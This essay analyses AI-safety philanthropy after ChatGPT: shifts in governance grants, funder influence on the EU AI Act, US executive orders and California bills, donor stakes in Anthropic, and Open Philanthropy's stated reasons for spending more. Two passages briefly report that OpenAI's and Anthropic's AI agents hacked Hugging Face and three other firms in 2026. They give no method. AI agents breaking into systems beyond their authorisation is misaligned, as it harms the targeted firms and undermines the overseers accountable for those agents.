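Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was also moving towards practical rules. He announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he would step away on 8 March, initially for about three months, to work directly on AI safety. He planned to begin with safety standards, which would be written expectations that a company would not build or release an AI system that systematic tests showed to be too dangerous. Companies would adopt the standards voluntarily, and governments might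 later make them compulsory. Karnofsky wanted to help the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, write standards strict enough to protect people and practical enough for the big laboratories to accept.

Karnofsky did not return to his old job. His *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023) announced in July that Berger would run the organisation alone. The following April, Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, to study which AI capabilities might make a catastrophe more likely and how to catch early warning signs, according to Berger's *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024). A co-founder giving up the top job to work on standards is stronger evidence of changed priorities than a list headed "tentative", but it doesn't show where the grants went.

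The newsletter in which Open Philanthropy reported his departure also invited applications for AI governance grants. The call for proposals covered six subjects:

- technical AI governance, such as ways to test models, oversee computing power or protect a model from theft;
- policy development, meaning government proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and carry out;
- frontier company policy, including incident reporting and commitments to take stronger precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability;
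- international AI governance;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, such as research on when transformative AI might arrive and how it could cause harm.

Only the last of these closely resembles the research on goals that Muehlhauser described in 2020. The other five are mostly about rules and how to make them work. Policy development was missing from the 12 ideas, two of which, liability and antitrust, reappeared under the heading of law. Even applicants who proposed research did better if their results could affect strategy, company practice or government policy. Coefficient Giving suggested asking whether any of the most plausible answers would have concrete implications.

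The call ran until 25 January 2026. It is good evidence of what the governance team wanted from outsiders, but weaker evidence of what the team funded, because the organisation's own staff initiate most of its grants.

Tallinn's stated priorities have become practical too. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling rules, veto committees, and off-switches. Liability and off-switches were also among Muehlhauser's 12 proposals.

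### What the grants were for

If the money moved from long-range research to policy, research should have a smaller share of the grants after ChatGPT and policy a larger one. The table sorts two samples of grants by main purpose. The early sample is all 18 grants from 2018 to 2020 that are marked as more than 90% governance in Muehlhauser's 2020 list. The later sample is 35 grants the same funder made from April 2023 to 2026, each worth at least $200,000 and mainly for governance. These come from public records, including Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* and Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, and are neither a random sample nor a complete list.

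"Research" here means work that isn't aimed at a particular law or decision. "Policy" includes drafting proposals, advising officials and advocacy. "Monitoring" means testing AI systems or building tools that let outsiders test them.

| Main purpose | 2018–2020 (18 grants) | 2023–2026 (35 awards) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 6: Allan Dafoe's group (2), Andrew Lohn's work (2), MIT, Stanford | 9: GovAI (4), Epoch AI (3), MIT, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
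| Policy | 11: Wilson Center (3), CNAS (3), CSET, CSIS, WestExec, Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, World Economic Forum | 20: RAND (5), IAPS (3), CNAS, Tony Blair Institute, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Safe AI Forum, Center for Responsible Innovation, SeedAI, Global Shield, Good Ancestors, Institute for Security and Technology, Centre for International Governance Innovation, Foundation for American Innovation, Oxford's Blavatnik School |
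| Talent | 1: scholarships | 2: GovAI field-building, Training for Good |
| Monitoring | 0 | 4: RAND's Canary, OpenMined, University of Illinois, Forecasting Research Institute |

Policy made up 61% of the early grants and 57% of the later ones, so its share did not rise. Research's share fell from 33% to 26%, and the difference went to monitoring. The samples are small enough that classifying a few grants differently would noticeably change these percentages.

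Several grants could reasonably go in another row. Four of RAND's five policy gifts paid for a training programme as well as a research fund, so they might belong under talent. The Wilson Center's early grants also paid partly for training officials. If both sets move to talent, policy's share is 44% of the early sample and 46% of the later one, still almost no change.

Epoch and the MIT group measure trends in AI, so one could count their work as monitoring rather than research. Research's share would then fall from 28% of the early grants to 14% of the later ones. This is the strongest case for a move away from long-range research, but the money would have moved to monitoring rather than policy.

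GovAI is hard to classify because its general support covers everything from theory to work on the EU's code. Counting GovAI's grants and Dafoe's earlier ones as policy would raise policy's share to 72% before ChatGPT and 69% after. The Stanford grant and Lohn's early work on how far people can trust machine-learning systems could also count as policy, which would make the early programme look even more practical. The Oxford programme might count as talent because it also trains researchers.

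Comparing dollar amounts gives a different picture. The 35 later awards total about $184 million, with $99 million for research, $62 million for policy, $22 million for monitoring and less than $1 million for talent. Research comes first only because of Epoch's $68 million renewal in 2026. Without it, research has 27% of the money and policy 53%. In the early sample, CSET's $55 million outweighs everything else. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI* records the 2020 grant to GovAI as $450,000 to host two senior researchers and a postdoc, less than a hundredth of CSET's total.

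The talent figures are too low for two reasons. The later sample leaves out Horizon's $11.8 million, probably because the funding decision dates from 2022, and Coefficient files many training grants under a separate heading.

The records therefore don't show a simple shift in funding from scholars to lobbyists. Open Philanthropy was already paying for seminars, outreach and expert advice in Washington by 2018. In the 2020 post, Muehlhauser expected much of the work it funded to address "more immediate, tractable issues", provided that the work might also improve the long-run outcome. Research on the long run has also continued. MIT received $3.6 million in 2025 for its study of AI trends, and GovAI received another $2.8 million that June, four months after its previous general support grant.

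The policy work did become more specific. The early policy grants mostly paid for people who could advise officials on whatever came up, while some later ones funded projects on particular policy instruments. The Institute for Security and Technology received $240,597 for an initiative on chip export controls. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received $713,000 in February 2024 to develop risk management frameworks and analyse AI standards, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. That grant followed support in April 2022, so some of the specific work began before ChatGPT.

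Monitoring is the clearest addition. Laws that require testing are of little use if nobody can do the tests, but in 2020 Open Philanthropy's governance list had no grant mainly for monitoring. OpenMined received $10.9 million in June 2025 for "secure enclaves", protected areas of a computer where an outsider can test a model without being able to copy it. The University of Illinois received $615,000 to audit AI systems with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

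### Did funders turn to policy too early?

Some critics think the funders began asking for laws before anyone knew which laws would help. The economist Tyler Cowen attacked Muehlhauser's list within days in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), published on Marginal Revolution. He thought compulsory security features on chips would amount to a surveillance society for computers and drive activity underground. He also complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the proposals.

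The second complaint is more serious for a funder that had itself emphasised uncertainty about whether an intervention would help or harm. Muehlhauser justified "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" by citing a survey in which half of the responding experts saw a reasonable chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Such a survey can show that experts are worried, but not that a licence for large computing clusters would reduce the danger, or that it would not push development to a less careful country.

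Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, used Open Philanthropy's writing on other subjects to argue against the case for AI rules. The organisation had written that the growth of even well-intentioned regulation raises costs and slows progress, which Frazier thought could have come from the Republican platform. A funder can consistently oppose most regulation and support some. Muehlhauser said much the same in a paragraph he added to his list the day after publication, writing that America generally over-regulates. But a funder with that view needs a good explanation of why AI is different and why these particular rules would avoid the usual faults.

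*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that the government respond to this uncertainty by avoiding overregulation in the short term while building its ability to act later. It argues that some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Several of the 12 ideas look compatible with that approach. Regulators would learn from incident reports where the dangers are, and money for information security would be useful under most views of the future. Requiring a licence to develop frontier models fits less easily, because it restricts companies immediately and relies on officials already knowing what to refuse.

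One argument for giving policy advice early is that legislators do not wait for researchers to finish. Muehlhauser published his list because many people had been asking him for policy ideas, and Congress was going to debate AI whether or not he answered. If a law is coming anyway, an adviser who waits for the evidence may lose the chance to improve it. This is a good argument for helping to improve bills that others have introduced, but a weaker one for promoting a new licensing system that might otherwise never have reached Congress.

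### Or do they still prefer scholars?

People who work on legislation often make the opposite complaint, that good ideas have been plentiful for years but too few people are turning them into bills and persuading legislators to vote for them. One advocate estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate in 2025, and that grantmakers' staff leaned even further towards research. On this view, funders back papers because they know how to judge them.

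Ideas were certainly not scarce. By July 2023 there were enough collections of them for someone to compile *List of lists of government AI policy ideas* (2023). And the sample gives the advocates some support. The records mention advocacy or "issue promotion" for only four of the 35 later awards:

- Global Shield, $2.3 million for advocacy on catastrophic risks;
- the Center for Responsible Innovation, $3 million, which also covered policy research and education;
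- Good Ancestors, $580,236, for work on policy measures in Australia;
- the Foundation for American Innovation, $423,500, as an exit grant.

Together the four received $6.3 million, about 3% of the money, or 5% if Epoch's renewal is excluded from the total. One of the four was losing its funder, and another worked outside America.

The 2024 call had a similar leaning. It invited people to develop and vet proposals, not to campaign for them. Research projects were meant to be led by someone with a record of high-quality research, preferably based at a think tank or academic laboratory, and none of the standard grant types was for advocacy. An advocacy group could still apply for general support, where it had to meet a higher bar, or under "other projects", where its odds were lower by default.

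However, public records probably understate spending on advocacy, because tax rules lead donors to fund campaigns in other ways and Open Philanthropy does not publish every grant. If its governance team spent close to the $10 million to $30 million mentioned for American advocacy in its 2023 job advertisement, the published grants show only a small part of that spending.

The advocates also object to the way funders judge applications. The 2024 call published its criteria, which included a plausible route to reducing catastrophic risk, past achievements, good strategic judgement, awareness of what might go wrong, and cost. But staff weighed them "holistically", without published scores or weights, so a grantmaker trained in research could favour familiar work without noticing. Scoring would make such a bias easier to see, but it could introduce another. Meetings with congressional staff and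 citations of research are easy to count, but it is harder to find out whether they mattered.

Both complaints may be right, since funders could have turned to policy too soon and also chosen too many scholars to work on it. But addressing the first would mean paying for studies of whether licensing helps before anyone promotes it, while addressing the second would mean hiring people to write the bill. In the summer of 2026, Coefficient was advertising jobs in Washington on American AI policy, which could bring more people with legislative experience into its grant decisions.

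## Did the funding shape policy, and is it independent of the AI companies?

Both complaints assume that funded groups can change what governments do, which is hard to establish. Several organisations usually ask for the same provision, and some officials wanted it before anyone asked. Groups that depend on donations have a strong incentive to claim credit for a policy, and legislators prefer not to credit lobbyists. Failed campaigns also get less publicity, so readers can't estimate the success rate from a funder's list of achievements.

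Influence is still much clearer in some cases than in others. A group's influence is documented when records or first-hand accounts show that it contributed to the text of a policy. It is plausible when the group had access to policymakers and asked for something close to what they adopted. It is unsupported when the only evidence is the group's own claim or a coincidence of timing.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

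The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Most of its duties applied to particular "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and law enforcement. Models that could do many different things fitted this scheme badly, and by early 2022 the draft would have exempted them altogether.

The Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office with a team of three in mid-2021. The team wanted the exemption removed. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) describes a hearing at which the institute's president, Max Tegmark, asked the European Parliament to make general-purpose systems meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The institute warned that an exemption would shift liability from the American and Chinese firms that own the models to the European companies that use them.

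The final Act, which Parliament passed in March 2024, does cover these models. Developers must meet transparency requirements, and those with the largest models must also address "systemic risk".

Lawmakers were listening to the institute. According to a NEWS.am summary, Politico reported in November 2022 that the institute had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament working on the Act, called its staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their expertise, but thought they sometimes worried too much about technology.

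But many others wanted the same thing. At the March hearing, the president of another organisation, ALLAI, also opposed the exemption, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell said many AI researchers found it puzzling. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through Parliament, wanted "as few exclusions as possible". In a brief with more than 50 signatories, the AI Now Institute, better known for its work on AI's present harms, argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI.

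In late 2022, the Council, which represents the member states, proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). ChatGPT had been released so recently that it is very unlikely to have been the main reason, which makes it more likely that earlier lobbying mattered. On this evidence, the Future of Life Institute plausibly influenced the Act, but the Act might well have covered these models anyway.

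Near the end of the 2023 negotiations over the EU AI Act, there was an attempt to exempt "foundation models", the large models on which other products run. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of this exemption among the campaign group's achievements. ControlAI did campaign against it, but the group's own account is the only evidence that the campaign decided the outcome.

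The rules have survived so far. A 2026 law postponed the requirements for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028, but it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December 2026, after their AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the possible fines at up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

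Companies have also had a say in how the rules work in practice. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft of the Code of Practice "regulatory overreach", and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology firms succeeded in weakening the Code. The Future of Life Institute is still involved, and in April 2026 it sent the Commission comments on how to evaluate models and bring enforcement cases (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

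The growth in funding after ChatGPT contributed little to any of this. The institute opened its Brussels office and spoke to Parliament before ChatGPT existed, and its backers included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Open Philanthropy's last recorded grant to it was made in 2018.

### Reports to the American government

The evidence of influence is better for President Biden's 2023 executive order and its reporting requirements, because RAND admitted to advising on some of the order's provisions. The admission is more credible because RAND was under criticism at the time and had good reason to play down its part. Who wrote how much of the text is still disputed.

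That influence ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Executive orders appeal to advisers because only a few officials need persuading, but the next president can cancel them with a signature. The European rules took almost three years to pass and are much harder to undo.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to assess the risks of their models before deployment and protected whistleblowers at AI companies. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was one of the bill's sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an organisation that promotes a bill and often helps to draft it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

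A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers.

CAIS's role in SB 1047 is documented, but Newsom vetoed that bill. CAIS's influence on the law California later adopted is plausible but not documented. The later bill kept the whistleblower protections and some of the same aims, but it also drew on a report from experts Newsom convened after the veto. SB 1047 may have made its successor look moderate, or the fight over it may have delayed supporters by a year.

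Open Philanthropy was ending its funding of CAIS while SB 1047 went through the legislature. Its exit grant of October 2023 was meant to cover roughly that period, but the money went to the charity, not its lobbying arm. The largest funder therefore had at most an indirect role in the best-known American bill on frontier AI.

### The donors' stakes in AI companies

Donors' influence on policy matters more if they stand to gain from it, and several existential-risk funders have had close ties to the companies the proposed rules would regulate.

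The first tie was to OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy committed $30 million in 2017 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, interview with Horizon's director). Good Ventures paid the money over three years, and Open Philanthropy said at the time that it wanted to play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, according to Newsio. OpenAI was then a non-profit, so the grant was not an investment. Open Philanthropy also had a say there through Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025).

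Three of the main sources of money for AI safety bought shares in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. *Neuron Makers* records that Tallinn led the company's first funding round, of $124 million, and that Dustin Moskovitz took part. FTX later invested $500 million, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake for $884 million in 2024. Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its safety policy, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

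In early 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave up their stake. The Washington Examiner reports that it had grown to roughly $500 million and that they transferred it to their charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A New York Times article, quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), says only that the shares went to a non-profit, which the couple's spokesman declined to name.

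The stake was worth billions by the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The company had been valued at $380 billion in February. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, then fell towards $1 trillion by 28 November. Whichever charity still held the shares could have lost about 40% of their value in those nine days.

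### An objection that needs no bad faith

Critics can question the field's independence without accusing anyone of taking orders from Anthropic. A growing share of the money for groups that propose rules for AI companies depends on the value of those companies, so a law strict enough to halt the development of frontier models would shrink the budget for AI safety. Grantmakers may sincerely find moderate proposals more sensible. Applicants will notice which proposals get funded, and groups that want to stop the companies will be short of money. The field could drift towards rules that the companies find acceptable even if each grant looked reasonable.

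Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions* reports that Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The rejection proves little, since a funder could reject PauseAI for many other reasons. But when one funder dominates a field, it is hard to tell whether it rejected a group for those reasons or to protect an AI company.

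Investigators can have the same problem as advocates. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because much of the next wave of giving is expected to come from people who got rich from AI shares.

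An investor in an AI company could also gain from regulation. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in 2025 (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The concern is that a company will support rules it can meet more easily than its rivals can. An Anthropic shareholder might therefore want regulation that burdens competitors and oppose regulation that slows everyone. This makes the conflict of interest harder to detect, because either supporting or opposing a law could be self-serving.

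### Which replies answer it?

The objection is weakest for grants already made. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Transformer's figures imply that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion in early 2026. A $500 million Anthropic stake is about 5% of that, too little to explain a programme that began six years before the company existed. But a $2 billion stake would be a fifth, so this argument weakens as the shares gain value.

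Giving the stake to charity means that Moskovitz and Tuna will not get richer if a law helps Anthropic. But a charity that owns the shares can still do more of what it considers good when their price rises, and its managers may care about that at least as much as an investor cares about profit. The secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can't check who controls the shares, when they will be sold or which grants they pay for. The transfer also doesn't affect any shares that Tallinn has kept.

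Defenders can also point out that people in the field criticise Anthropic harshly. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) explains in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS accused Anthropic of weakening its own safety policy and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Tegmark was among the signatories.

This is weak evidence about Coefficient, because CAIS had received its exit grant three years earlier and may have had nothing to lose. It is better evidence about Tallinn, who gave CAIS $1 million in 2024 after leading Anthropic's first funding round. Transformer is a more useful example for Coefficient, its main funder. It disclosed that funding in the same article that reported Elmore's accusation and questioned whether money from Anthropic's staff would compromise the groups that monitor the company.

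Moskovitz has criticised the company too. On the day of its listing, he told the New York Times that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". A donor trying to protect the share price would not say this, so it counts against the idea that he funds AI safety to help Anthropic. It does not show whether grantmakers are passing over groups that would push harder for a slowdown.

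More donors would reduce the dominance of a single funder. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of AI safety funding and asked others to correct its blind spots. That year it expanded its partnerships team, which works with other donors, from two people to ten. However, the success it cited was more than $300 million for global health and wellbeing, which does not diversify funding for AI policy.

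The field's independence also depends on who the new donors are. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Coefficient is popular with the company's executives. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That may be true today, but if Anthropic's staff become the main new source of money, the field will still depend on one company's shares, even with more donors.

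Recipients can protect themselves by refusing some gifts. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and CAIS and two other research groups have no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. METR's rule, as it described it, doesn't cover grants from a foundation that holds shares in AI companies. A foundation could close this gap by disclosing those holdings and selling them on a fixed schedule, so that no grant decision could depend on the share price.

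None of the replies fully answers the charge that funders select groups whose proposals the companies can tolerate. Testing this charge would require a list of rejected applicants and the policies each supported. The charge would look much stronger if Coefficient turned down groups that favour a halt much more often than equally capable groups that favour testing and disclosure.

### The April 2026 documents

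On 17 April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They concern Jason Matheny's time in the Biden White House, from March 2021 to June 2022. Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, to help develop the administration's AI policies. Buchanan came on loan from Georgetown University under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

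The newspaper connected this to Anthropic in three steps. CSET, where both men had worked, got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz, who financed Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic around the time they entered the White House. Buchanan then became one of the main architects of restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them.

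Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied" with legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but did not print one. Senator Ted Cruz did not respond to the newspaper's questions. He had argued in 2024 that large AI companies were using such appointments to influence policy from the inside.

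The documents show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. This weakens the accusation in one respect, because taxpayers ultimately paid for his position, which they did not do for Horizon's fellows.

The link to Anthropic is unsupported. The company's letter in favour of export controls came in 2025, long after Buchanan had begun working on them, and many officials wanted the controls for military reasons. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated anyone's opinions. The documents are better evidence of influence through the people the government hired. Open Philanthropy had paid for CSET so that well-informed people would be ready when the government needed advice on AI, and within about two years of its launch the White House had hired two of them. A donor can influence policy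 this way without telling these experts what to think, so voters might reasonably want to know who paid for their earlier work.

### Did advocates provoke their opponents?

In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Berger wrote that a more explicit and better organised lobby against AI safety regulation had emerged that year. He thought part of this was easy to explain, because companies and governments had more at stake in AI and the technology had not caused any large public harm despite safety advocates' warnings. But he admitted that he "didn't predict this degree of countermobilization against safety in advance".

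The admission is significant because the organisation had thought about backlash before. In 2019 it worried that early attention to CSET might lead to premature regulation, and its calculations allowed for the possibility that some grants do harm. It seems to have thought less about the harm that failed advocacy can do when a defeated bill leaves behind aggrieved opponents with money and staff.

Much of the opposition would probably have formed anyway. Large technology firms were lobbying against parts of the EU's AI Act before anyone had introduced SB 1047, and Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* describes a network of people from a Republican consultancy who are campaigning against AI laws. Sweeping proposals from the other side have provoked a similar reaction. When Congress debated a ban on state AI laws in 2025, resistance formed suddenly, and Hyperdimensional's *Dice in the Air*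 compares it to the fight over SB 1047.

Berger nevertheless wondered whether there had been "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates", and gave two possible examples. The original California bill seemed to have mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents who might have accepted a narrower one. Advocates had also made damaging enemies among supporters of open-source AI models, which anyone can use and modify. He thought a different approach might have avoided that conflict, since safety researchers had also benefited from models they could download and study.

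## What reasons did the funders give, and were any of them new arguments?

Berger's annual reviews are also the fullest public explanation any of these funders has given for spending more. A funder could have four kinds of reason for such a decision. Someone may make a new argument that the danger is real or that money can reduce it. New evidence may strengthen an existing argument. New opportunities may arise because politicians start to listen or more capable people want to work on the problem. Finally, the available money may change because the funder gets richer or poorer or another donor leaves the field.

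A funder that responds to another donor's bankruptcy, rather than to a new argument, may not have changed its mind about the problem.

### Open Philanthropy's account

At the end of 2022 Open Philanthropy began an internal process to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on how to divide their money between global health and catastrophic risks. In March 2024 Berger reported the conclusion that the case for giving the next dollar to catastrophic risks had become stronger, and he gave five main reasons.

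| Reason | Kind | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's assets fell by half, then recovered half the loss | Money | No |
| The FTX Future Fund collapsed | Money | No |
| The set of projects worth funding was growing by about 50% a year | Chance to act | No |
| New laws, summits and safety institutes showed that policy could change | Chance to act | Yes |
| Rapid progress made AI look more important to Berger | New evidence | Yes |

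None of these arguments is new. Three of the five would also have justified spending more on pandemic preparedness, and only the fourth is mainly about policy.

Losing money was a reason for Open Philanthropy to spend more on catastrophic risks. In March 2024 its assets were still about 25% below their 2021 level, largely because of the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. A poorer funder has to raise its "bar", the least good per dollar that it will accept. Berger argued that this affects health grants more, because most of them are close to the bar, while grants for catastrophic risks range from far above it to far below.

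Suppose the bar rises from 10 units of good per dollar to 12. Health charities that produce 11 units all drop out. A catastrophic-risk project rated at 40 keeps its grant, and one rated at 3 was never going to get one. The loss of wealth therefore argued for giving catastrophic risks a larger share of the budget, though not necessarily a larger sum. Open Philanthropy did cut health spending sharply in one place: it allocated $350 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2022 and then planned only $100 million a year. (GiveWell's success in attracting other donors was another reason for that cut.)

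Berger assessed the surge of interest in AI with the three tests Open Philanthropy uses to choose causes: how important a problem is, how neglected, and how tractable, meaning how much a donor can do about it. Publicity had made AI risk less neglected, which alone would be a reason to give less, but Berger saw little money from other philanthropists and so thought a donor was needed as much as before. On tractability, he pointed to legislation, international meetings and the AI safety institutes in America, Britain and Japan. People now considered a much wider range of policies possible.

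His reason about importance was that continued rapid progress had personally led him to expect AI to transform society more than he had previously thought. Some of his colleagues were less surprised because they had already expected such breakthroughs. The public's interest surprised Open Philanthropy as a whole more than the technology did.

Berger wrote in his previous review, published in spring 2023, that Open Philanthropy had decided in the fall of 2022 to reconsider the split between its two portfolios. His reasons were that its grant programmes for long-term risks had matured enough to use more money productively, and that the fall in assets had made trade-offs between causes more direct. He did not mention ChatGPT, and the decision to reconsider probably came before its release, though the chatbot's success may have influenced the result later.

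Open Philanthropy had also planned to grow before ChatGPT was released. Early in 2022 it aimed to triple its total annual giving by 2025, from roughly $400 million, which implies about $1.2 billion. It dropped the target when the stock market fell. In 2025 it gave more than $1 billion across all causes, close to the original target. The division between causes may have changed, but a large part of the overall growth looks like the earlier plan, delayed by the fall in the market.

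### Why a rival's collapse made the next dollar worth more

The FTX Future Fund supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy, which had expected the fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Berger admitted this forecast was badly wrong. When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future philanthropic spending on catastrophic risks by more than half.

If donors pay for the best projects first, each remaining dollar becomes more valuable when there are fewer of them. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that total benefit grows with the logarithm of spending. Under that assumption, going from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. If S is total spending and k is a constant, then:

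total benefit = k × ln(S)

value of the next dollar = k ÷ S

The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to total spending. If a funder lowers its estimate of the field's long-run funding from $20 billion to $8 billion, the next dollar becomes 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times as valuable. These totals are illustrative, since Berger gave only the "factor of two" and no dollar figures.

This reasoning would apply even if the danger from AI hadn't changed and the funder had learned nothing about the technology between 2021 and 2024. But it depends on what the funder had expected from FTX. Most of the lost billions existed only in a forecast, and a donor who had always doubted that forecast would have had much less reason to adjust. The loss of the Future Fund's actual grants left a gap, but a far smaller one than the calculation implies.

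Open Philanthropy's logarithmic formula also assumes that only the amount of money changed. Fraud at FTX embarrassed the effective altruism movement, which may have made it harder for grantees to recruit people or win politicians' trust. If so, this lowered the value of the next dollar even as the scarcity of money raised it, and the formula accounts only for the scarcity.

One grant shows how strongly expected funding had influenced decisions. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford for workshops and conferences on catastrophic risks, when FTX's huge promises made money seem plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the venue was no less useful for workshops, but the grant would no longer have met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell. Berger did not consider this kind of reversal a mistake in itself, and thought that a funder with no such grants would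 have been spending too cautiously before. He did regret the harm to other people's reputations from a purchase that critics could call a castle.

### How spending could double while the bar stayed high

Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks, but it kept the higher funding bar it had adopted after the FTX collapse. That bar meant rejecting projects it would once have funded.

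The logarithmic example shows one way to reconcile them. A funder should keep giving until the value of the next dollar falls to its bar. With $20 billion of expected spending, that value is k ÷ 20 billion. Suppose the bar then doubles to k ÷ 10 billion, while expected spending drops to $8 billion. The funder should add $2 billion to its plans, because the next dollar is worth more than the new bar until the total reaches $10 billion. The remaining donor therefore spends more than it had planned, even though the field receives half the total originally expected and its weaker projects go unfunded.

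Growth in the number of good projects matters at least as much. When Open Philanthropy set its new bar in early 2023, it ranked nearly all its grants for long-term risks from the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-linked funders. By dollar value, about 40% of its own grants clearly met the new bar and about 70% met it at least conditionally, so 55% was a reasonable estimate of the share that met it. Excluding the other 45% is a large cut for a portfolio whose grants were supposed to vary so much in quality that moving the bar would have little effect.

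If the fundable projects then grow by 50% a year, the cut does not last long. Suppose grants were worth 100 before the cut and 55 of that survives the new bar. A year later, projects worth 83 clear it, then 124, then 186, and the total passes 200 early in the fourth year. This simple projection leaves out projects that had lost FTX's support, and including them would shorten the time. At 20% growth, though, doubling the original 100 would take about seven years. Berger warned that growth might already be slowing, and Open Philanthropy had not decided whether it would then lower the bar or spend the money on other causes.

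Open Philanthropy's finances also allowed for a doubling. In early 2023 it had calculated how quickly it could spend the capital available for long-term risks. With a real return of 5% a year, spending 8% of the initial capital annually would use it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would make it last about 50. Open Philanthropy could roughly double its spending before reaching the 20-year pace. The calculation assumed that 30% to 50% of all its money would go to these risks, and it did not depend on whether ChatGPT had changed politics.

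The funder partly caused the 50% growth itself, because some of the people it had helped bring into the field later started organisations that needed grants. A funder that builds a field this way will tend to find more to fund, even if nothing changes outside the field.

### What the other funders said

Jaan Tallinn's reason for funding, the danger from AI, predated ChatGPT. In November 2020, Kahn's *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* described him as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about that danger. By 2023, he seems to have lost confidence in one of his methods. He had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, partly to "displace money that doesn't care" about safety. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he thought this attempt to steer the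 technology had failed.

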